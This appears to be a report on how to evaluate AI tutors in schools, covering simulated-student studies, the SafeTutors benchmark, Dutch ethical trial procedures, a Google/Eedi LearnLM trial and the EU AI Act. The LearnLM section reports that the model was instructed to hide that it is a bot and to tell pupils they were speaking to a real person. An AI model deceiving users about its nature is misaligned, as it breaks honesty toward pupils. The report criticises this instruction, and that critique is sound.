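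*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real use of Abertay University's own tutor. The researchers, in Dundee, first ran the tutor through 14,143 exchanges with simulated learners of six types. They then offered it to 41 master's students, eight of whom answered a survey.

The simulation matched some of what the students reported. The chat function worked well in the simulation, and all eight students found its answers accurate. The tutor also served simulated learners with little knowledge less well, which fits the students' complaints about rigid questioning. The tutor scored 0.81 for overall adaptability in the simulation, just above the target of 0.80, but only three of the eight students agreed that it adapted properly when they were unsure. One student resorted to pasting the tutor's own text back to it to move the conversation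 on. Two students met repeated quiz questions, a fault the simulation could not have detected.

The survey had only eight volunteers, most of whom used the tutor just once or twice. Rumble and colleagues also identify a flaw that a larger survey wouldn't fix. The formulas that set how confused a simulated learner was came from the same family as those the tutor used to detect confusion, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

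### Testing the tutor instead

Researchers can avoid imitating a pupil by assessing only what the tutor says. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, March 2026) does this with scripted student messages, so it needs no real or simulated students.

The researchers start from the idea that a tutor can do harm while being correct and polite. In their example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests putting 2 into the equation to see what happens. An unsafe one replies that x is 5 and shows every step, which leaves the student nothing to do.

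Hazra and colleagues sort the harms an AI tutor can cause into 11 categories with 48 sub-risks, drawn from research on learning. Cognitive risk means the tutor does the student's thinking, and metacognitive risk means it weakens the student's ability to judge their own work. Other categories include false or misleading content, explanations pitched at the wrong level, helping students pass off the tutor's work as their own, and "pedagogical relationship risk", where a student trusts the tutor too much, depends on it or becomes attached to it.

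The scripts cover maths, physics and chemistry. They include 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in which the student sends five to eight messages, each pushing a little harder towards a particular failure. Three AI models judge each reply as safe or unsafe, and the majority decides. The harm rate is the share of replies in a category that the judges call unsafe. Two doctoral students with teaching experience also labelled a sample by hand, and the researchers report substantial agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

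The researchers tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Most open-weight models had harm rates above 60% in most categories. Larger models were not consistently safer. In one family, the largest model did better than the smallest in 17 of 33 comparisons and worse in 14.

Longer conversations made most categories of harm worse. GPT-5 mini's harm rate exceeded 60% in two of the 11 categories on single physics questions, but in ten during conversations. Across all the models, pedagogical relationship risk rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. False or misleading content was the exception, falling from about 61% to 12%. A school that checked only the tutor's factual accuracy would therefore have concluded that it did better in longer conversations.

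Hazra and colleagues wrote the scripts to provoke failures and used another model to remove the ones that seemed too innocent, so the harm rate of 78% is not the share of ordinary pupils who would come to harm. They also tested general models, which can behave differently under a company's instructions, as the two versions of GPT-4 in the Turkish trial did. Newer models may also do better.

Some of what the judges call unsafe may do no harm. They apply theories of learning that favour hints over answers, but the college students in the American GPT-5 experiment did better with immediate answers than with hints. SafeTutors would probably have given the more effective tutor a lower score. The test is good at showing what a tutor does under pressure, but a school needs other evidence about whether that behaviour matters for its pupils.

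### Is it risk-free?

Jiang and Zhang are right that simulated students are "not subject to ethical limitations" in the way that children are, because a simulated student cannot lose a year of maths. But a forecast based on simulated students is useful only if somebody acts on it, and if it is wrong, real pupils bear the consequences.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new tools harm learning, and that a simulation flags half of the harmful tools and a quarter of the harmless ones. It would flag 30 tools and pass 70, including 10 harmful ones. The share of harmful tools would fall from one in five to one in seven, a worthwhile improvement. But a district that skipped the trial because a tool had passed the simulation would still have a one in seven chance of giving a harmful tool to all its pupils, and without a comparison like the Turkish one it might not notice the harm.

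Jiang and Zhang offer simulation as a preliminary check and want controlled trials before wide adoption, so their proposal is more cautious than its subtitle. But the people most tempted to rely on a forecast are those with no time for a trial. South Korea's ministry, for example, would probably have welcomed favourable results from a simulation of 10,000 pupils.

The forecast is also likely to fail where a school most needs it, when a new tutor does harm in a way that nobody has yet recorded. A model learns about students from records of past students, who used older tools or none, so little in its training data would lead it to predict such harm. Jiang and Zhang concede that relying on earlier findings may keep their simulated students from showing new or unexpected behaviour.

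For the same reason, forecasts will probably be worst for the kinds of pupils who are rare in the records. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that simulations may be biased towards some demographic groups and could unintentionally harm under-represented ones. They advise checking any simulation separately for each group. A school with three deaf pupils, or a dozen who arrived last year speaking another language, could receive a forecast that is accurate on average but wrong for all of those pupils. The Tsinghua test, with 42 simulated students, was too small to show whether this happens.

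Simulation still requires children's data, because the best simulated pupils in these studies were trained on messages from real ones. Companies that want better simulations will want more of those messages, and somebody has to ask the pupils and their parents for permission.

### Screening out and letting in

Even so, simulation can already help a school reject bad designs. A tool that gives a scripted student full solutions after two polite requests will do the same for a real one, and a school can detect this without a theory of child development. The English school with eight year-9 classes could write a hundred such conversations on its own syllabus. Staff could play the pupils, as before, but they would tire after a few afternoons, whereas software can rerun all hundred conversations whenever the vendor updates the tutor, even mid-term.

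Researchers can also use simulation to decide which designs to try first. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) compares six chatbot response styles and a class without AI, using 20 simulated students over 15 or 50 days. Each student's stress, self-reliance and dependence on AI are variables in a program. The spread in the results comes from the 20 students in a single run, so a second run might rank the styles differently. But a team that can try only two styles with real pupils has to choose them somehow, and simulation is probably better than guessing. This makes it a sensible first stage before prototype tests and trials with people.

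A tool that fails such a test needs repair or a closer look, since some failures will be false alarms. Passing shows only that the tool avoids the failures somebody thought to script or simulate. None of these studies shows that a simulation can predict how much a tool will raise or lower pupils' learning, so a pass can't justify giving the tool to a whole school system. Scarlatos and colleagues, who want simulated students to succeed, also recommend that developers test educational AI thoroughly with real students before deploying it widely.

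This could change if simulations began to predict the results of real trials, but there are few trials to check them against. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 papers on AI tutors published up to August and found that ten measured what people learned. Only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The published results are also a doubtful test because they may be in a model's training data.

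New trials avoid that problem. Before the first lesson, a district could ask the vendor for a forecast based on simulated students and seal it. After the exam, the district would compare the forecast with the real result and with the guess that the tool makes no difference. This would add almost no cost, and after twenty or thirty such trials school systems would know how far to trust the next forecast.

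## Staged trials: the Dutch procedures and a supervised tutor in British schools

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that forecasts and simulations will always miss some effects of a new technology, which people discover only once it is in use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he concludes that introducing a new technology into society is a social experiment, whether or not anybody calls it one. On this view, a school system that gives pupils an untried AI tutor is experimenting on them and should meet the conditions for doing so responsibly.

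Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a computer built into a pair of spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. When he was writing, engineers had run nuclear power stations for over fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging waste that may need safe storage for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, teachers have been familiar for decades with software that marks quizzes and picks the next exercise, but chatbots that write their own explanations have been around for only a few years. No pupil has yet had a chatbot tutor from the age of six to sixteen.

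Van de Poel does not reject foresight, but he thinks it can mislead as well as fall short. His example is "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, has admitted that it is unlikely, yet it drew attention away from more pressing questions about nanotechnology. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. Van de Poel's answer is to introduce the technology in small steps, watching what happens and adjusting before taking the next one. He takes this idea partly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted social reform to proceed by limited experiments.

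### Sixteen conditions

Martin and Schinzinger, in a textbook on engineering ethics, had made informed consent the main test of such experiments. Van de Poel thinks it can't serve as that test. It is often impossible to find everyone a technology will affect, and if each of them had to agree, one refusal could block something that would greatly benefit the rest. The information a sensible person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. In a classroom, a pupil who refuses the chatbot still sits in lessons that the teacher has planned around it, and the school can't tell parents on a consent form what ten years of chatbot tutoring will do.

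To find something broader than consent, he went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's criteria for approving research, and sorted their articles under four principles from medical ethics. These are close to the three in the Belmont Report, except that the duty to avoid harm (non-maleficence) stands apart from the duty to do good (beneficence). He then rewrote the obligations to suit technology, which gave him sixteen conditions:

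- Non-maleficence accounts for seven. Experimenters should first use any other reasonable means of learning about the risks. They should monitor data and risks while protecting privacy, be able and willing to change or stop the experiment, and contain the risks as far as is reasonable. They should scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that nobody gets locked in to the technology, and avoid experiments that undermine people's resilience.
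- Beneficence accounts for two. It must be reasonable to expect some benefit to society, and it must be clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment, including stopping it.
- Respect for autonomy accounts for four. The experimenters must inform the subjects and get approval from a democratically legitimate body. Subjects must have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw.
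- Justice accounts for three. Vulnerable people should stay out of the experiment, or get extra protection or a particular benefit from it. The hazards and benefits should fall fairly, and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Approval by a democratic body takes the place of each person's consent. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority could then sacrifice a few people for everyone else's good. To prevent this, he relies on people's rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and on the conditions about justice.

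The condition about benefit is lenient, and almost any vendor of a maths tutor could satisfy it. He does not ask experimenters to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about a truly new technology to do that. The condition about vulnerable people is much stricter for schools. Every pupil is a child, so every school trial has to offer extra protection or a particular benefit.

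Van de Poel says that the list is "not intended as a checklist". He regards each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and the full list as a framework for public argument. That is sensible for a philosopher, but an ethics committee with many proposals to review in little time needs to know what to ask for.

### Four procedures

Van de Poel later worked on that problem with three colleagues from Dutch universities. In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) observe that research ethics committees assume researchers can foresee the social consequences of what they study. The paper condenses the sixteen conditions into four procedures for trials of AI in education.

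Gradual testing borrows from the way companies bring drugs to market. Researchers first ask the people involved what effects they want and fear from the tool. They then test a prototype with a few users in a controlled setting, run a field experiment in real classes, and repeat it with a representative sample. The small tests show whether the idea works at all before large field experiments measure whether it works in ordinary schools. Starting small also means that few pupils are affected if something goes wrong early.

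Studies need to be designed to detect side effects. Dekker and colleagues want the software to include a visible way for users to report problems, and they also call for a data management plan, a privacy assessment and measurement of long-term effects. Some side effects are foreseeable trade-offs. For example, a tool that gives each pupil separate work may reduce group work, so researchers should measure how much pupils still talk to one another. Others will emerge only from open-ended interviews. Dekker and colleagues suggest learning from aviation and biosafety, which have long experience of reporting incidents.

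Under explainability and severity, researchers register in advance how they expect the tool to help, what they predict, who is responsible for what and when they would stop. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Earlier success isn't enough, because it may reflect a correlation, and without a tested explanation nobody knows whether the tool will work somewhere else.

Democratic oversight starts with an advisory group for each experiment, which includes at least one student and one teacher if the experiment affects both. A public committee above it would handle the riskier cases. The model is American biosafety, where local committees can refer high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. Ethics committees could adopt the other three procedures with their existing staff and forms, but a country would have to create the public committee.

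### How the demands rise

Dekker and colleagues don't want a spelling checker to go through all of this, so their requirements depend on how automated a tool is. They use a six-level scale that the education researcher Inge Molenaar adapted from self-driving cars. It runs from level 1, where the teacher does everything, to level 6, where the software does. The table shows the requirements for the levels in between. The test stages are always the same: prototype, field experiment, and field experiment with a representative sample.

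| Level | The teacher | Three test stages | Reporting problems | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keeps full control; the tool assists | Recommended | Users can easily report them | Ethics committee and local advisory council |
| 3 | No longer controls everything | Recommended | Users can easily report them | Either body can refer the case to a public committee |
| 4 and 5 | Leaves oversight to the tool at times | Required | Researchers actively look for them, with extra consent | Either body can refer the case to a public committee |
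| 6 | Has no oversight | Required | Researchers actively look for them, with extra consent | Referral to a public committee is compulsory |

The big change comes at level 4, where a teacher is no longer always watching and able to answer for what happens. From that level on, Dekker and colleagues make the researchers responsible for noticing trouble. The trial at the English school with eight year-9 classes would be at level 4 or higher, because each pupil would be typing to the AI tutor alone while one teacher looked after 28 of them. The one-term trial would count as a small field experiment at most, and the tool would still need testing in a representative sample of schools before general use.

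The level depends as much on how a class uses the software as on the software itself. A chatbot is a level 2 tool when it is on the classroom screen and the teacher chooses what to ask it, but its level is much higher when students use it on thirty laptops.

Dekker and colleagues concede that the scale is too crude to capture every difference between tools, but defend it because responsibility shifts when human oversight is removed. That is a good reason to use the scale to track responsibility, but it is a less reliable guide to harm. In the second Turkish trial, teachers used an AI assistant to write notes and exams, which puts the assistant at about level 2, and their pupils' motivation fell. The Dutch procedures would have recommended staged testing of that assistant but not required it.

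### What the committees said

*Usable procedures for responsible experiments with artificial intelligence in education* (2026) reports two rounds of comments on such procedures from 21 members of Dutch research ethics committees, who would have to apply them. The members largely agreed that experiments with AI need ethical procedures beyond the standard ones for research on people. After the first round, the researchers clarified their terms, described the process better and distinguished general-purpose AI from AI made for education. In the second round, every member agreed that the procedures were clear and useful.

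That result is encouraging, but the members were judging a document the researchers had just revised to meet members' objections. Clear instructions can still be slow or awkward to apply to a real proposal.

The members disagreed with one part of the scheme. They thought ordinary committees could deal with most cases and saw no need to send any automatically to a specialised one. Members may rate their own committees highly, but they have a practical point. If a national public committee must approve every level 6 experiment and no such committee exists, the experiments can't take place, while companies can still sell the same tools to schools. But a university's ethics committee has no democratic mandate, so it couldn't give the democratic approval van de Poel requires. For state schools, an elected school board or council could perhaps give it.

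### A tutor with a person in between

A trial in British schools shows what precautions a careful company takes without such rules. Google ran it in May and June 2025 with Eedi, whose maths platform hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons. Their paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, came out that December and does not cite the Dutch procedures.

The trial tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, came from five schools and already spent an hour a week on the Eedi platform, working through short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a common misconception. Before the trial, a pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong saw a hint that somebody had written in advance for that mistake.

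For the seven weeks of the trial, 91 randomly chosen pupils kept the hints, while the other 74 got a live chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or check ones drafted by LearnLM. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception. It was told to ask short questions that helped the pupil find the mistake, without giving the answer. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had to rewrite every draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

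The design was considerate of the pupils. Those in the comparison group kept their existing support and could still ask for a tutor at any time, so they lost nothing by being in it. Pupils in the other group could cancel a chat and get the hint instead.

### Three drafts in four

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they altered only a character or two, usually to delete an emoji. A typical chat had about eight drafts, so tutors made a real change to about two of them.

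The edits show what LearnLM would have got wrong without supervision. The most common problem, behind 44% of the edits, was pace, as LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this, and one described the model trying to dig deeper while the child was asking, "Can I go now?" Tutors edited about one draft in nine for pace, so an unsupervised LearnLM could have frustrated many pupils. Other edits made messages clearer or less artificial in tone.

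Google and Eedi report that none of LearnLM's drafts were harmful or risky and that five, or 0.1% of the total, contained factual errors. In one, LearnLM treated 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. In another, it put the Chinese word for triangle into an English sentence. But the tutors who did this audit reviewed only the 926 drafts that had been edited or rewritten during the trial. They would have missed any mistake that a tutor had approved unchanged, so there may have been more than five.

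A tutor would be very unlikely to approve a harmful message unchanged, so the count of zero harmful messages is more trustworthy. Even so, with none in 3,617 messages, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,200, or one chat in 150 at eight messages a chat. The real rate may be far lower, but a school system with 100,000 pupils, each having one chat a week, would need to know, because at that upper limit it would see several hundred chats containing a harmful message every week.

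### How much the pupils learned

Google and Eedi measured whether pupils then got the same question right, whether they got any later question in the unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. They adjusted the figures for how well each pupil had done before the trial.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
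|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Within a unit, LearnLM with a tutor did about as well as a tutor alone, and both did much better than hints. Pupils were 5.5 percentage points more likely to begin the next topic with a correct answer after a LearnLM chat than after a purely human one (last column), and this result attracted attention. Pupils who had needed no help on the previous unit did only slightly better than the LearnLM group, at 69%.

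Google and Eedi overstate the result here when they describe a clear advantage for LearnLM. They put the probability that it was better than human tutors at 93.6%, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Four times as many chats, from perhaps twenty schools, would halve the width of that range and probably settle whether LearnLM is better.

The comparison may also be biased because it covers only pupils who went on to the next unit the same day, which happened after 75% of the human chats and 70% of the LearnLM ones. If the longer questioning made some weaker pupils give up for the day, those who remained would look better than they should. The five-point difference is small and may be chance. The comparison with hints has another weakness. The researchers counted cancelled chats as hints, and pupils who cancel may differ from those who stay. For the first outcome,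 the gap of over 25 points is too big for this to matter much.

The trial did not measure what pupils remembered a month later, because the next unit came on the same day. Google and Eedi acknowledge that they could not measure LearnLM's cumulative effect, because each pupil kept switching between it and human tutors. They recommend a longer study in which each pupil has one kind of help throughout.

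### The trial and the Dutch procedures

A qualified person had full control of every message, so the supervised tutor probably belongs at level 2, where staged testing is only a recommendation. The trial meets much of the gradual testing procedure because it was small, used a platform the schools knew, and tested a model the researchers had already evaluated. It was a field experiment, but its sample was not representative. The five schools' exam results varied a good deal, but between 2% and 11% of pupils at each school spoke English as an additional language, below the national average. A model that teaches by asking written questions may work differently for a pupil who is still learning English.

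The LearnLM trial had excellent safeguards against immediate harm. A teacher read every message before it reached a pupil, which is a stronger check than any test with scripted pupils. The trial did little to look for slower side effects. It did not measure dependence, patience or interest in maths, and only 27 pupils answered the final survey, which asked how helpful the support had been. One welcome side effect emerged in interviews, where three of the five tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM.

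The trial falls short on explainability and severity. Google and Eedi call it exploratory and describe neither a registered prediction nor a stopping rule. They theorized that pupils learn more from questions that help them find their own mistakes than from explanations, but they didn't vary the questioning to test this. The finding that American college students learned more from immediate answers than from hints is a reason not to take the theory for granted.

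Oversight was the weakest part of the trial. A committee at Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory whose staff helped run the trial, reviewed the plan. Google and Eedi call the review independent, and the committee's members may well have been conscientious, but the committee was part of the company that owned the product. Google and Eedi mention no advisory group of pupils, teachers or parents.

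Such a group might have objected to LearnLM's instructions. Every pupil gave informed consent, and the researchers told them that tutors might use AI. But the chat window looked the same whoever had written the message, and the model was instructed to pose as a named tutor: "Do not let students know you are a bot". One sample reply for rude pupils reminded them that they were speaking to a real person. This was partly true in the trial, since a person approved each message, but it would be a lie in a version without the tutor. The researchers had a reason to hide the source during the trial, because pupils might try less hard for a machine, but they could have told pupils afterwards which chats were which. They don't report doing so, and they mention consent from pupils and tutors but not permission from parents.

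### Taking away the supervisor

The main objection to relying on this trial is that the supervision may not last. Google and Eedi ran an informal test after the trial, in which six tutors worked while six others played pupils and kept opening new chats. Tutors handled 3.5 chats at once when checking LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 when writing replies themselves. Each checked chat took longer, though, so output rose only from about 35 chats an hour to 41. The cost per chat fell by 14%, from just under £1 to 86p.

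Less than half a penny of that 86p pays for the AI, and the rest pays for the tutor. Any school or company looking for savings will see that removing the tutor would make each chat over two hundred times cheaper, while keeping the tutor saves 14p. Full supervision could also weaken without anyone deciding to end it, because a tutor who has approved the last forty messages and has three other pupils waiting will read the next one less closely.

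Google and Eedi argue that their results support "a possible role" for AI tutors in helping educators teach individually at scale. They do not claim to have tested LearnLM alone, and they say their design could not measure efficiency properly. This is a fair description of their evidence, but the paper's title mentions only AI tutoring and is easier to remember than these caveats.

The Dutch procedures deal with this objection rather well. Without the checking tutor, LearnLM would move from about level 2 to level 4 or higher, the three test stages would become compulsory, and the researchers would have to look for problems themselves. The unsupervised tutor would in effect be a new product, and a good result for the supervised one would justify only starting to test it. Developers could also withdraw supervision in steps and make a comparison at each one. For instance, tutors could check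 every message, then only those that a filter flags, then a random sample. Edits for pace would be a useful early signal, because tutors made them so often.

### A tool that changes before the results arrive

Unlike a drug, software changes between its first trial and its last. The LearnLM trial ended in June 2025. When Google and Eedi published the results in December, they advised anyone repeating the trial to use a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they had not tested in it. If each stage takes about seven months from first lesson to published result, as this one did, three stages take nearly two years, and few AI products stay unchanged for that long.

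Dekker and colleagues do not answer this directly, but their third procedure suggests a partial answer. Researchers who have tested why a tool works, and not only whether it does, can better apply the result to new settings, and a new version of the tool is a kind of new setting. If trials had shown that LearnLM helped because it asked about the pupil's specific misconception, Eedi could use scripted chats to check in an afternoon whether the next model still does so. Van de Poel also expects a technology to change during the experiment, since the small steps are meant to improve it.

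The reply works for minor updates. It is weaker for a new model that behaves in new ways that the scripted tests don't cover, and it depends on someone having tested the mechanism, which the LearnLM trial did not do. A vendor can at least keep the same version throughout a trial. After that, a school system could accept small updates on scripted tests alone and ask for another field experiment whenever the tool's teaching changes.

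### Companies that go straight to schools

The third objection is that a company can ignore all this. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google opened its Gemini chatbot to school pupils of all ages in August 2026. On 3 November, Google announced Guided Learning, a tutoring feature that asks step-by-step questions instead of giving final answers, for every Google Classroom in the world, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). It will be the default chatbot there, according to *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026). Guided Learning's teaching method resembles the one in the British trial, but qualified tutors could not approve each message at that scale.

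Dekker and colleagues accept that companies experiment on a large scale, sometimes several times a day, and seldom publish the results. They want this work held to the same ethical standards as university research. They consider voluntary industry standards for managing AI helpful but insufficient, because those standards don't cover research practice or education. They point out that drug companies follow ethics rules largely because a regulator won't let an unapproved drug on the market, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act could create a similar barrier for school software. They also warn that overly strict rules can stifle innovation or drive companies to countries with looser rules.

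As customers, schools can act before any such law is passed. Dekker and colleagues want them to demand reliable evidence of benefits and side effects before buying or endorsing a tool, and to join together where one institution has too little influence alone. This would probably work with a company like Eedi, which needs schools to sign up, but it works less well for a free feature added to software a district already depends on. In November 2026, Rubin reported in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* that Google had told schools they could keep its search engine only if they accepted its AI tools. Van de Poel's condition about avoiding lock-in applies directly to these schools.

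The last reply is that a late trial is better than none. Governments can organise or require trials after a product has reached the public, and make good results a condition for public money or for use in state schools. Some late testing is under way. Accelerate, an American education group, commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools in real classrooms during the 2025–26 school year. It promises in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) to publish a synopsis of every evaluation, including those with disappointing results.

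A late trial does not protect pupils who used the tool before it. It also needs pupils without the tool, who are hard to find once a feature is on by default everywhere. Districts that have turned it off are a poor comparison, for the same reason that the Korean schools which declined the AI textbooks were. A late trial most needs a switch that the school system controls. According to Rubin, Fairfax County in Virginia has built one for a related feature, AI-generated answers in search results, which a browser plug-in hides from pupils. A district with such a plug-in could install it in half its schools, chosen by lottery, and compare what the pupils learn.

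## The EU AI Act: assessment and consent required by law

A school district can't make a company look for harms before releasing a chatbot, but the European Union's AI Act requires this for some school software. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts duties on providers, the companies or other bodies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and on deployers, which here are the schools and authorities that use it. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, so the Act's effect on schools depends largely on which school software is in that class.

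### Four uses and one ban

The amended text of the Act's Annex III, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four high-risk uses of AI in education. The table pairs them with examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which explain how the Commission interprets the list.

| Listed use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
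|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission, or assigning people to schools and courses | Software that allocates children to public schools | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final mark | A pronunciation tool that only gives the learner feedback |
| Assessing the level of education a person will receive | Software that recommends beginner or advanced classes for new students | A tool that suggests courses to students from their own interests |
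| Watching for cheating in tests | Face recognition and keystroke analysis during an exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

The Commission is concerned that these systems can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living, and that badly designed ones can repeat past discrimination, for example against women or people with disabilities.

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow clerical job such as averaging a year's marks. The provider must record its reasons for claiming this exemption before selling the system. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to judge or predict things about them, is never exempt.

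Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company can't sell a school a camera that scores pupils' boredom, even if every parent agrees. Researchers who want to know whether an AI tutor bores pupils will have to ask the pupils instead of using such a system.

### Software that grades essays

Suppose a state secondary school in Lyon buys software that reads pupils' essays and proposes a mark out of 20. The software is high-risk if the marks count towards the year's grade, even though a teacher can overrule it, but not if it only comments on drafts.

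The seller of a high-risk system must manage risks and quality, control its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, register the product in a public EU database and monitor it after the sale, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Under Article 9 of the Act, managing risks means identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, reducing them, and testing the system before it goes on sale. The seller must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. For an essay grader, the obvious things to test are whether it marks down pupils writing in a second language and whether it rewards length.

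The maker of an essay grader certifies its own product and does not need an outside inspector's approval. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve independent assessors, according to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July.

The school has a duty as well. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* sets out. The school in Lyon would have to write down:

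- how it will use the marks
- for how long and how often
- which groups of pupils the software will affect
- what could go wrong for each group
- which staff will check the marks
- what the school will do if something does go wrong.

Staff might write in the assessment that newly arrived pupils could get unfairly low marks, and that a teacher will therefore re-mark twenty essays a month. This is close to a premortem required by law. Staff could do it in an afternoon, but none of the six items requires anyone to find out whether pupils' writing gets better or worse.

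The classification depends on the purpose the seller states, but a teacher may use a program sold only for feedback and copy its suggested marks into the gradebook. Under Article 25, a school that changes a system's use to a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the seller's duties. The original company normally has to help with documentation, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. A school that marks exams with a general chatbot also becomes its provider, though few teachers are likely to know this.

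### A chatbot for homework

The high-risk rules do not apply when a pupil chooses to ask a general chatbot for help at home. Under the European Commission's interpretation, they also do not apply when a teacher tells the whole class to use it, because the chatbot supports learning and does not grade anyone. The main rule that still applies in the classroom is in Article 50, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The British maths tutor had instructions to hide that it was a bot, which an unsupervised version could not lawfully do in the EU.

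Under the Commission's interpretation, a company could offer the plain chatbot from the Turkish maths trial to every school in Europe without a high-risk assessment, and schools would not have to do one either. The guided tutoring that Google added to its classroom software in November 2026 would also not count as high-risk, as long as its results aren't used in grading.

### Does an adaptive tutor steer learning?

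An AI tutor that adapts to a pupil's results is harder to classify. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". This seems to include a tutor that marks a pupil's answers and then chooses harder or easier exercises.

The European Commission nevertheless puts adaptive tutors outside the high-risk class. It applies the rule only to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not to formative assessment, the continuous checking that helps a pupil improve. This is sensible, because if every adjustment counted, a spelling app that repeated the words a child got wrong would need technical documentation and an entry in an EU database. The word "steer" also keeps some meaning on this reading, since a school can use an end-of-year test to send a pupil to a remedial course.

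But two passages in the Commission's own draft suggest otherwise. One describes evaluations that automatically steer later teaching, for example by recommending remedial modules or adaptive materials. The other, under the third listed use (the level of education a person will receive), includes systems that determine which "training module" a student should follow next, which is most of what many adaptive tutors do.

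The rule is probably best read as excluding small adjustments but treating a tutor as steering learning once its adjustments add up to a placement. For example, a tutor might keep a 13-year-old on easy fractions from September to June while her classmates move on to algebra. Nobody has graded her, yet she is as far from the advanced class as if she had failed a placement test. A workable criterion would be whether the tutor can hold back part of the syllabus without a teacher deciding so.

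The Commission published its guidelines for comment in May 2026. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, still described them as a draft after the Omnibus appeared in late July. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. Until it rules, a cautious vendor would treat a tutor that controls progression as high-risk, though a vendor could cite the Commission's draft guidelines to argue otherwise.

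### Testing on real pupils

The Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a product is sold, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (text in ETO AGORA), which plainly include classrooms. Unlike the American Common Rule, the Act's testing rules apply to anyone who tests a high-risk product before selling it, whoever funds the test, including a university that plans to release one.

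Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in the real world. The provider must write a plan that covers the aims, methods, places, people and duration of the test, and send it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider must also register the test, agree with the school on who does what, and give extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. Qualified people must oversee the test, and any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

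A test may last up to six months, and the provider may extend it once, by up to six more, if it notifies the authority and explains why. A test covering a ten-month school year therefore needs the extension. The limit protects pupils from indefinite testing, but it also makes tests too short to measure how several years with an AI tutor affect a child.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who takes part in a test to give informed consent beforehand. They must be told that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage. They must also be told how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or disregarded. A legal representative can consent for a child. The Act sets no age at which pupils decide for themselves, which presumably leaves that to national law, and it does not require the child's separate consent.

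The right to reversal works well for grades. If the essay grader gives a pupil 8 out of 20, a teacher can read the essay and replace the mark. The right is much less useful when AI is used for teaching, because nobody can reverse a term of practice in which a pupil relied on the software instead of thinking.

### When one family refuses

If one family in a class of 28 refuses consent while the essay grader is still in testing, the teacher marks that pupil's essays by hand and the other 27 stay in the test. The pupil must not suffer for the refusal, so the teacher's marks should come back about as quickly as the software's and count in the same way.

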